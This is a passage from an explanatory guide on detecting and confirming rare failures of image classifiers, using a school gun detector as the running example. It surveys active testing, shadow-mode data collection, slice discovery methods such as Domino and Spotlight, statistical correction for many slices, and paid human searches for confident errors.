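Two groups are a crude division, because some flagged frames are much more suspicious than others. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, gave every image its own probability of selection, proportional to the loss they expected on it. When the goal is to count errors, the expected loss is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong. People label the chosen image, and the process repeats. If N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels the team can afford, and q the probability of choosing the image picked at step m, then

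estimated loss = (1/M) × Σ vₘ × lossₘ,

where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If every remaining image is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. In a large pool, an image twice as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about a half. The weights correct for deliberately favouring suspicious images, as the 20 and the 1,980 did in the two-group example.

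If the true losses were known, choosing images in proportion to them would give the exact answer from a single label. In practice, the researchers estimated the losses with a surrogate, a second model that makes its own predictions of the labels. Using the classifier as its own surrogate amounts to sampling by uncertainty. For one standard network, trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, this was worse than sampling at random. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked best there because it made different mistakes from the network and so could expose the network's errors. In larger experiments, the original network's uncertainty understated the loss on some confident errors by orders of magnitude, while a group of separately trained networks caught most of them. With this group as the surrogate, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier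 image sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reports that random sampling beat the 2021 method on CIFAR-100 and another image set, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The paper's improved version adds a strong pretrained model that labels the entire pool. The simplest form calculates what the classifier's loss would be if those labels were all correct, then uses the human labels to estimate how far off that figure is. If the pretrained model's labels implied 900 errors in the school's pool, and the weighted human labels suggested that this was 95 too few, the estimate would be 995.

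Over 1,000 trials with 500 labels each, this method was more accurate than random sampling in nearly every setting, and its confidence intervals reached the intended reliability sooner. But those intervals depend on large samples, and the classifiers tested almost certainly erred far more often than once in a thousand images. If the surrogate and the pretrained model both assign an error a very low probability, the image has a tiny chance of selection and receives a huge weight if selected. Liu and Feng report the same problem in driving simulations, where the enormous variance of such weights can make the method very inefficient for complex scenarios. Kossen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving every image a minimum probability of selection.

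### Shadow mode and triggers

A car maker has to choose what to record as well as what to label, since its vehicles produce far more video than they can send back. In shadow mode, a new system runs alongside the one in control. Tesla described this, in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, as having "features run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were doing this, and that it could compare the new system's decisions with what the drivers did.

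When a driving system runs silently, the driver's behaviour provides imperfect labels without manual annotation. If the system would have braked but the driver carried on safely, the system may have detected something that wasn't there. A school can also run a new gun detector silently on its live cameras for a term, with the alerts switched off, but guards don't react visibly to every frame, so the school would have to compare the new detector with the old one. That comparison would again miss errors that both detectors make.

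Triggers determine which sensor data a car sends back. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2021), a Tesla patent document, describes a design in which a small classifier scores an intermediate result from the car's main network. The score helps determine whether the car transmits the sensor data for training. Because the main network has already done most of the processing, such a trigger should need little extra computation. Engineers could train one to look for whatever they lack examples of, such as bicycles on the backs of cars. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists simpler triggers based on emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes using a language model to generate triggers.

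*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Tesla joins these steps into a loop it calls the data engine. The cars collect data, software labels it and updates the tests, engineers retrain the network, and the new version goes back into shadow mode. It is harder to establish how many failures this loop finds and how many it misses. Liu and Feng complained in 2024 that the literature gave no details of Tesla's shadow testing.

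In the hypothetical school system, a trigger that fired on one frame in 100,000 would return about 8,200 frames a day. The team would still need a small random sample of the frames that set off no trigger, for the same reason that it labels unflagged frames.

Jiang and colleagues have published fuller results for Waymo's rare-example mining. They started with human labels for 10 per cent of the footage, used the rareness scores to choose 6 per cent of the remaining vehicles for people to label, and had a program label the rest. The resulting detector matched one trained entirely on human labels, for both ordinary and large vehicles. They also tried using the true labels, which wouldn't be available in practice, to select vehicles that the detector got wrong or was unsure about. This didn't help, because it mostly selected objects too hidden or distant for any detector to learn from.

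That finding applies to training. A measure of how often a detector fails should also include the hopeless cases, so Kossen and colleagues keep them in. A school should do the same with frames of tiny, distant pistols. Training on them may not improve the detector, but testing on them would show that the school needs another camera.

Collecting more footage does not always add variety. One practitioner quoted in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) complained that the many self-driving cars around San Francisco "just collect the same data over and over". Practitioners also described setting vehicles to capture particular circumstances and adjusting those settings remotely. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that a fleet's recordings contain only what the fleet has already driven through, and looks for unusual scenes in ordinary drivers' dashcam videos from 17 American cities. A school could likewise ask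 other schools for footage.

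## Grouping known errors to find what they share

After sampling and labelling, a team needs to find out what the errors have in common. Suppose the school's team has labelled 8,000 pictures of held objects that are not guns, mostly from suspicious frames, and the detector classified 400 of them as guns. Someone could look through the 400 in an afternoon and would probably notice if many showed umbrellas. A pattern in only 15 pictures is much easier to miss. The errors alone also can't establish that umbrellas are a problem, because the detector may classify hundreds of other umbrellas correctly.

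Slice discovery methods are programs that search labelled pictures for slices on which a classifier does badly. For example, a car detector might do badly on vintage vehicles, as Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) suggest in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. A full search has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every labelled picture, including those the classifier got right.
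2. Group the pictures by their content and by whether the classifier got them wrong.
3. Describe in words what the pictures in each high-error group share.
4. Collect new pictures that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

Without the measurement on new pictures, the description is only a guess. Yet most papers that introduce these methods leave it out, according to Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

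### Domino, step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) computes the embeddings with CLIP, an image-text model, so that it can later find words that describe a group of pictures. Many later papers build on Domino or compare their methods with it.

To form the groups, Domino assumes that every picture belongs to one of 25 slices. Each slice has a typical embedding, a typical spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of classifier answers. The program adjusts all of these to make the following sum as large as possible:

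Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embeddingᵢ | slice j) × [P(labelᵢ | slice j) × P(answerᵢ | slice j)]^γ.

The outer sum runs over the pictures and the inner sum over the slices. The exponent γ controls how much the errors count compared with the content. An embedding contains a hundred or more numbers, while a picture has only one label and one answer, so the content could easily outweigh the errors. This is probably why ordinary clustering often missed the weak slices when Eyuboglu and colleagues added the classifier's loss to the embedding as one more number.

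The paper sets γ to 10, which gives errors a strong influence on the grouping. Suppose the detector answers "gun" on 90 per cent of the pictures in slice A and 10 per cent of those in slice B. A picture that got the answer "gun" would then favour A by 9 to 1, and raising 9 to the tenth power increases that to about 3.5 billion to 1. The picture will go into A unless its content fits B far better. The paper advises users to lower γ if the errors in a group have little else in common, and to raise it if the program finds groups of similar pictures on which the classifier does well.

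The program starts from groups in which nearly all the pictures have the same label and the same answer from the classifier, so that false alarms and missed guns aren't mixed. It then alternates between estimating which slice each picture belongs to and updating the slices. Finally, it returns the slices whose answers differ most from their labels.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which removes whatever is typical of that class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For ImageNet, the phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. Because each phrase included only one word from the list, Domino could produce "umbrella" but not a longer description such as "small object protruding from a hand at hip level".

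Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a classifier with a known weakness. They produced the weaknesses by making one kind of example rare, making a property misleading, or giving one kind of example wrong labels. Of the combinations, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known slice 36 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35 per cent of the rare slices, 41 per cent of those with a misleading property and 39 per cent of those with wrong labels.

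Some of the misses may not be failures, because a trained classifier can have other weaknesses that Domino found instead. Rare slices were the hardest to find, even though "rare" meant between 1 and 10 per cent of a class, and this is a more serious limit for long-tail work. For photographs with a misleading property, Domino did worse than a much simpler method, which sorts pictures by their label and the classifier's answer. For a gun detector, this gives four groups: correct alarms, false alarms, missed guns and correct silences. The sorting takes minutes, so a team should do it first.

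### Spotlights and directions

Domino divides up the whole collection. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search for one region at a time where the classifier does badly, using embeddings from the classifier's own last hidden layer. A spotlight has a centre and a width, and gives each picture a weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ × distanceᵢ², 0),

where distanceᵢ is how far the picture's embedding is from the centre, and a larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The program moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ kᵢ. Left to itself, it would shrink the spotlight onto the single worst picture, so the researchers require the weights to add up to at least a minimum size. After finding one region, the program discounts the losses there and searches again.

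They tried this on a classifier that guesses the perceived gender of faces. Five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, though the program had no labels for any of these properties. The individual pictures with the highest losses showed no clear pattern. On chest X-rays the results were less convincing. Two spotlights contained images with a letter "R" at the side or with very high contrast, but a plain list of the worst errors also made both patterns easy to see. The researchers, who noted that they were not radiologists, could not tell what the images in the other spotlights had in common.

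The minimum size of a spotlight is a problem for rare failures. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set it at 2 per cent of the collection, because smaller spotlights showed no clear theme. In the school's 8,000 pictures, the weights would have to add up to at least 160. A failure mode with 15 pictures would supply less than a tenth of that weight, and a person reviewing the result might miss it.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) describe a third approach, which works without groups, in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. For each class, they train a simple program called a linear support vector machine to predict from a picture's CLIP embedding whether the classifier got it right. The program finds the flat boundary that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The failure direction is at right angles to that boundary, and the further a picture lies along it,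 the more likely the classifier is to misclassify it.

In one test, a classifier learned to tell old faces from young ones using a training set in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the test pictures but 89 per cent of those the method flagged. In another test, the researchers removed most pictures of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method chose the right caption from a short list for 80 per cent of the classes.

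The team can also test the boundary on pictures that the program didn't train on. If it can't predict errors there, the errors probably have no simple shared cause. But each class has only one direction, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only the most prominent failure. This is a severe restriction for a yes-or-no classifier, since umbrellas, phones and clarinets all belong to "not a gun" and would share one direction. The team could reduce the problem by sorting the objects into types and finding a direction for each.

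All three methods assume that pictures with similar embeddings fail for similar reasons, which isn't always true. A detector might mistake one black umbrella for a gun because it looks like a rifle, and another because someone labelled a similar umbrella "gun" in the training set. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* instead groups test pictures by how the training data influenced the model's predictions for them. This should put the two umbrellas in separate groups, which matters because the two errors need different fixes.

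### Concepts, reports and hypotheses

More recently, researchers have tried harder to establish why a classifier fails on a group of images. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then chooses a label using only those scores. A model for recognising guns might score "has a trigger", "metallic" and "held at the hip". Because the label depends only on the concept scores, researchers can switch a concept on or off and see how much the model's output changes.

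CB-SLICE takes the pictures that the network misclassified and keeps the concepts that most affect those predictions. It groups the errors by their scores on these concepts, then lists the concepts that most strongly determine a picture's group. This can distinguish two causes of error that need different repairs. In some groups, the network gets a concept wrong, for example by labelling a bird medium-sized when it isn't. In others, it gets every listed concept right, but the combination was rare in its training data.

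The researchers tested CB-SLICE on four sets of pictures with known weak slices. They measured Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical pictures in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. With one way of training the network, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the four sets, Domino between 0.41 and 0.86, and Spotlight at most 0.13. CB-SLICE also found a weakness that nobody had planted. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the network often read a 3 on the right as a 2.

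These scores depend heavily on the test. Konforti and colleagues report that Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds, a standard set of images of birds against land or water backgrounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a score of 1.00 on the same set in *GH-ESD*. The difference is probably partly because Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are much scarcer. If so, Domino gets worse as failures get rarer, which makes it less suited to finding rare ones.

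A more basic limitation of CB-SLICE is that its concept list has to be complete enough to describe the failure. A list written before October 2025 might well have included "metallic" but not "sticks out slightly beyond the fingers". A team would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, either from scratch or on top of its existing detector.

Another way to explain failures is to use information that comes with the images. Liu and colleagues adapted Domino to chest X-rays by combining the embeddings of each image, its radiologist's report and its metadata, such as the angle of the X-ray. They ran 100 trials for each of their three planted failures, with 300 test images per trial, and reported the average Precision@10. The "no grouping" row gives the share of all errors that had the planted property.

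| Grouped by | Misleading property | Rare property | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata alone did best for the rare property because that property was the angle of the X-ray, which the metadata records. With flipped labels, metadata alone did worst, and more than half of its trials found no valid slice. Adding more information did not reliably help. The program explained each slice by looking for words that were more common in the reports or metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. It found "tube" and "line" when the misleading property was the presence of medical devices.

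Those scores are also somewhat inflated. The weak group always made up a fifth of the test images, and the researchers reported whichever of up to five slices best matched the planted failure. A team looking for unknown failures can't pick the best match because it doesn't know what the failure is. A school can still copy the idea easily, since every frame comes with a camera number, a date and a time. It can use these to define a slice such as "camera 12 after 4 p.m. in winter" without an embedding.

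Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, start from hypotheses instead of groups. From a short description of the task, a language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. It generates more from captions of sample images. A second model, which handles both images and text, then scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, from 0 to 1. If the classifier's errors become more common as this score rises, the program keeps the hypothesis.

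GH-ESD looks at single objects, so it suits gun detectors that first locate objects in a frame. It can also describe relations that a list of tags can't, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". To test it, the team pooled the errors of several models on more than 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On object detection, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best older method, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, 74 per cent of which matched a real failure, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36 per cent did.

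The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed the hypotheses and judged which slices matched, so the comparison may favour GH-ESD. The researchers also removed every error that didn't belong to one of their defined slices, which made the test easier than real use, where many errors fit no pattern.

### How often people draw the right conclusion

Most of these scores measure whether a program groups the right pictures together. An engineer still has to look at the pictures and work out what they have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students who had experience of machine learning. The photographs each contained one of five things a network was supposed to detect (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli). Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 slices, without knowing how the slices had been produced. Some came from Domino, some from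 a method called PlaneSpot, and some were errors chosen at random. For each slice, the student described where the network does badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard it was to write.

The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51 per cent) were correct.

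| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino's result is encouraging, but about one description in four was still wrong. The researchers did not check the other 44 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Those presumably include the rarest kinds of picture, so the study provides the least evidence about the failures that matter most for the long tail.

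The students could not have spotted the wrong descriptions by checking how many photographs they matched. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of those slices. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30 per cent of the slices, all three descriptions were different. A team could therefore ask several people to describe each slice separately and then test every description.

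A slice can be convincing but wrong if it leaves out similar pictures that the classifier gets right. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that gets 90 per cent of pictures of zebras with people right. A program that looks for errors could return only the other 10 per cent. Everyone who sees this slice will agree that it shows zebras with people and that the classifier got every picture wrong, and will wrongly conclude that it can't handle such pictures at all.

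Plumb and colleagues also designed a benchmark, without human participants, to measure false discoveries. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares, but deliberately mislabelled certain combinations, such as a square with a circle. The networks were almost always wrong on those combinations and about 99 per cent accurate on everything else, so the researchers knew every blind spot. They could then calculate the discovery rate, the share of true blind spots that a method finds, and the false discovery rate, the share of its slices that don't belong to any true blind spot. Researchers can't calculate the false discovery rate for ordinary photographs because they don't know all the true blind spots.

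PlaneSpot compresses each embedding to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence and groups the results. It matched or beat existing methods in many of its developers' experiments, but in a later study with students it did no better than Domino and perhaps worse. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method will help an engineer.

### Eight errors in forty pictures

Suppose a program divides the school's 8,000 pictures into 200 slices of 40. The detector is wrong on 5 per cent of the pictures overall, so a typical slice has two errors, but one slice of musical instruments has eight. If instruments were no harder than anything else, the chance of eight or more errors in that slice would be

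Σ C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 40,

or about 0.0007. Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 pictures are errors. Because the program looked at 200 slices, though, the chance that at least one of them would look this bad by luck is about 13 per cent.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the ordinary threshold of 0.05 by the number of slices, which gives 0.00025. The instruments slice doesn't meet this threshold, but would have with nine errors. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the slices the team accepts. It ranks the slices from least to most likely to be due to chance and compares the third, for example, with 3 × 0.05/200 = 0.00075. If three slices each had eight errors in 40 and the rest looked ordinary, all three would pass.

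Neither correction is enough if the program used the errors to form the slices, as Domino does. The calculation assumes that errors fall into slices by chance, but a program that grouped images only by whether they were errors could put all 400 errors into ten slices of 40, each with an error rate of 100 per cent. These slices would pass any correction but would be meaningless. Real methods also require the images in a slice to have similar content, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues run a similar risk when they keep a hypothesis based on the steepest rise in errors in any window of the ranked objects, since a window can contain as few as five objects. They also tried a version that tests the rise for statistical significance, and it worked about as well, even with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

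The team therefore needs new pictures before it concludes that instruments are a problem. It should write down the description first, then collect pictures that fit it without looking at the detector's answers, or it will repeat the mistake with the zebras. Suppose it photographs 40 more instruments and decides in advance to count five or more errors as confirmation. This test has about a 5 per cent chance of a false confirmation if the true error rate is 5 per cent, and a 92 per cent chance of a correct one if the rate is 20 per cent. A team that tests ten descriptions this way should require at least seven errors for each. Editing existing pictures, for example by replacing a clarinet with an umbrella in the same hands, can help to confirm the cause.

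Johnson and colleagues suggest that software should help users look for counter-evidence, such as pictures that fit the description but that the classifier labels correctly. Several of their students asked to see more than the 20 pictures in each slice. In the school's case, an engineer who could pull up another hundred pictures of instruments might abandon a bad hypothesis within minutes.

### Errors that nobody has labelled

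Slice discovery can only group errors that are already in the labelled data. If clarinets make up one in 10,000 of the held objects in the pool that the team samples from, there is a 45 per cent chance that the team's 8,000 pictures include none, and only a 19 per cent chance that they include two or more. Slice discovery needs at least two to find a pattern, whatever embedding or γ the team chooses.

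How well grouping works also depends on how many failure modes produce the errors. In the earlier example, two detectors each made about 100 errors on 10,000 images. Grouping would work very well for the detector with ten failure modes, because each mode would produce about ten errors. For the detector with 100,000 modes, the chance that even two of the 100 errors came from the same mode is only about 5 per cent. A program set to find 25 slices would still return 25, and people could probably describe many of them. Grouping could still help if the modes belonged to larger families with a shared cause, but the team would have to confirm each family on new pictures.

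For the same reason, finding no bad slices is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. d'Eon et al. and Eyuboglu et al. both warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security. Eyuboglu et al. add that teams should still test on accurately labelled images that represent the setting where they will use the classifier.

Methods that start from hypotheses can partly escape this limit, because a language model can suggest "a clarinet held like a rifle" even if nobody has photographed one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on the images' captions. Checking a hypothesis still requires pictures, though, and the program could not confirm or reject one about cars mostly hidden by trees because the collection had too few of them. A school's team could keep such undecided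 hypotheses as a list of things to photograph.

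## Asking people to search for failures

Sampling and grouping work only on pictures the team already has, but people can add new ones. A team that has never recorded a clarinet can ask somebody to carry one past the camera. Somebody who knows the school can think of the props cupboard, or the crutches that appear after the skiing holidays, and photograph them. People can also find errors on which the detector is confident, since somebody who thinks umbrellas look like rifles will try one.

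Such a search can be very informal. For *What Inception Net Doesn't See*, one person tried pictures from web searches on a well-known ImageNet classifier. The classifier didn't recognise upside-down cars, and it mistook sliced apples for cucumbers and geese in flight for warplanes. It recognised grooms in Western clothes, but not in Pakistani or Indian dress. The article lists only failures, so it is unclear how often the classifier gets such pictures right.

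### Paying for confident mistakes

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes paying online workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One classifier detected hate speech and another detected adult content. Both classified web pages rather than photographs, but the difficulty is the same as with missed guns. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier is right on 95 per cent of pages of each kind, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

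The first version of the scheme paid one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each mistake. Separate, trusted judges decided whether the classifier was wrong. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, so the workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately, but workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier had passed and one for harmless pages that it had flagged.

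In the final version, the reward depended on the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. People earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100 per cent confidence, and proportionally less if its confidence was 75 per cent. They also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence.

For comparison, reviewers checked a random sample spread evenly over the range of scores, which usually finds more errors than a plain random sample. The classifiers were wrong on 16 per cent of that sample for adult content and 9 per cent for hate speech, compared with just over 25 per cent and 27 per cent of the workers' submissions. A quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100 per cent confidence, while most errors in the random sample were near misses. The errors the workers found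 also had a lot in common, since a new model trained on some of them did well on the rest.

This is good evidence that paid searchers find confident errors, but weaker evidence that they do so with little effort. A worker may look at dozens of pages before submitting one, and the comparison includes only submitted pages. Because these pages were hand-picked, the 27 per cent isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use.

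### A public search through nine million photographs

Google tried a similar idea with photographs in a challenge called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). Participants searched Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs, most of whose labels came from a program. They picked from 23 labels, such as "bird", "muffin" and "funeral", and submitted photographs they expected classifiers to get wrong. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) explains that the organisers wanted unaltered photographs that people could reliably interpret. A submission earned points only if human raters disagreed with the average score from several models. If the models took a pile of bagels for doughnuts, the photograph could earn points twice, as a false "doughnut" and as a missed "bagel".

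*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that only ten people submitted entries. They sent in 13,683 valid pairs of a photograph and a label, 10,668 of them distinct. For each pair, 19 paid raters then judged whether the label applied. For 38.5 per cent of the pairs, fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed on a yes or a no. The label "bird" was hard to judge for paintings, team mascots and roast chickens.

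Of the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer, 72.8 per cent fooled at least one of six models and 10.8 per cent fooled all six. More than half of those that fooled all six involved something that looked like the labelled object, such as a bat with the label "bird". Misleading backgrounds were a factor in 30 per cent and unusual depictions in 33 per cent. The six models were variants of one network design, so a different kind of network might get many of these photographs right. Because everyone searched an existing collection, the challenge made little use of people's ability to imagine pictures outside it.

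### Following one failure to the next

Browsing is slow when failures are rare. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that helps a person follow up on each failure. The person types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to find matching pictures among 5 billion from the web. It then runs the model being tested on those pictures, and the person marks a few of its answers as right, wrong or off-topic.

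For the next round, the tool takes up to three marked pictures, favouring those on which the model was confidently wrong. It blends their embeddings with the embedding of the phrase and retrieves the pictures closest to the result. If the first errors show snowy signs, the next batch will contain more snow, and the person can rename the topic "stop sign partly covered by snow". A small program trained on the person's marks also moves likely errors to the top. When a topic stops yielding new errors, a language model suggests other topics, such as objects of the same shape or conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

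Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Each received a $25 gift card for an hour of their time. Sixteen tested an image classifier, sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector and eight tested a program that writes captions. Everyone did one round with the full tool and one with a plain text search, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers told them to change topic after eight or ten failures, so that nobody could get a high count from one easy topic.

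People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with plain search. Of the 40 people, 28 found at least one topic with the required eight or ten failures using the full tool, compared with 16 using plain search. Twelve people found two or more such topics with the full tool, and one person did with plain search. The commercial detector did miss stop signs partly covered by snow.

The researchers also compared topics from AdaVision sessions with slices that Domino had found and described automatically. They collected up to 50 new pictures for each description and measured how often two networks failed on them.

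| Source of the description | ViT-H/14, a large network | ResNet-50, an older network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with two ways of writing captions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures leave out Domino descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Such descriptions made up 62 per cent of the total with one way of writing captions. The AdaVision topics came from testing the large network, but the older network failed on them even more often.

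The comparison isn't quite fair, because Domino had only ImageNet's 50 test pictures of each object, and the large network got most of those right. The people could search 5 billion pictures, and the researchers used the five topics with the most failures for each object. The result supports giving a person a huge pool to search, but it doesn't establish that people are better than programs at grouping the same errors. A school could use its own unlabelled footage as the pool, though CLIP gets worse at finding pictures as descriptions become more complicated.

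### What testers don't think to try

People test what seems strange to them. In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) watched product managers and designers try to break an object detector. One manager had heard that such models have difficulty with people of colour, so he tried a picture with a dark-skinned person in it. He then tried one of somebody with facial tattoos. The detector missed both people. These were sensible guesses, but similar reasoning would probably never have led anyone to test an ordinary snack held at a slight angle near the hip.

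Some evidence suggests that what people find hard is a poor guide to what a model finds hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the mistakes of people and models on pictures that were blurred, faded or distorted in other ways. Overall, people's mistakes were more like other people's than any model's were. The evidence is indirect, because the people were recognising objects rather than guessing what would fool a classifier. If the result also holds for people searching for failures, a hundred testers may miss mostly the same failures as ten.

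Current models still make mistakes that few people would predict. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes failures shared by leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra. In one, a model asked to copy a misspelled word from a picture gives the correct spelling instead. Somebody who can read the word easily has no reason to think of using it as a test. The examples don't establish how common such failures are.

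One remedy is to tell testers something about how the classifier behaves. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes using a program to find simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident answers, then asking testers to find counterexamples. For a gun detector, a rule might be "a dark, narrow object in a raised hand is a gun". A tester who reads that rule will soon think of counterexamples such as hairbrushes and torches.

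Testers can also excuse a failure once they have seen it. Moore and colleagues' software, fAIlureNotes, makes this harder by having users draw a box around each object and name it before they run the model. The software then lists which objects the model got right, mislabelled, missed or reported unnecessarily. Ten designers and product managers tried fAIlureNotes and an ordinary demonstration page for the same model. All ten wrote down ways to handle the failures with fAIlureNotes, but none did with the demonstration page, although five described patterns aloud.

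The demonstration page had nowhere to save results, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of stating the answer first. But stating the answer for a yes-or-no detector takes a few seconds. If ZeroEyes had written down "clarinet, no alert" before a test like the one in Oviedo, it would have been harder to say afterwards that there was no error.

### Running a search at the school

The school's team can recruit the staff it interviewed for the test set, along with some people who don't know the building, since other communities carry and wear different things. A later search looked for harmful pictures from image generators, and one round involved communities in Sub-Saharan Africa (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*). Anyone photographing students with gun-like objects should do it when the building is otherwise empty, with the alerts disconnected and the police informed.

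Testers should get an hourly wage, so that they have less reason to send in doubtful cases, and a bonus for confident mistakes. False alarms and missed guns need separate tasks, or the team will get mostly false alarms. For false alarms, the bonus could be

bonus = $10 × score / k

for the kth confirmed picture of the same failure mode. Ten pictures of one umbrella that scores 0.98 would earn about $29, while one picture from each of ten failure modes with the same score would earn $98. For missed guns, 1 − score replaces the score.

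*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system for spotting fake images that uses a similar incentive. Contributors generate fake images and later earn a reward that depends on how often these fool the current detectors. As the detectors improve, old tricks stop earning rewards. The school could get the same effect by paying only for mistakes that the latest version still makes.

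The testers are paid to disagree with the detector, so other people have to confirm the true label. If the detector is wrong on 250 of 1,000 submissions, a single judge who makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time would accept about 238 real errors and 38 false ones, so 14 per cent of the accepted cases would be false. A majority vote of three such judges would cut that to 2 per cent if their mistakes were independent. They often won't be, because a confusing frame is likely to mislead several judges, so the judges should also be able to tag a frame as ambiguous.

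The judges shouldn't see the detector's answer, just as when relabelling apparent errors. The wording of the question may matter too. In CATS4ML, one set of raters said whether a label applied and another said whether a model's answer was correct. Their verdicts differed for 35.8 per cent of the pairs, nearly always because the verdict was clear in one task and ambiguous in the other. Some of the disagreement was probably chance, since the raters were different people.

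The team should expect to discard many of the examples people submit. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people write 3,466 questions about pictures and videos to test what general-purpose models can infer from a scene. Only 522 passed three rounds of review. On those, people scored 93.1 per cent and the best model scored 53.6 per cent. A school testing a gun detector would probably discard a smaller share, because the reviewers also rejected questions that tested only whether a model could see something, which is what a gun detector has to do.

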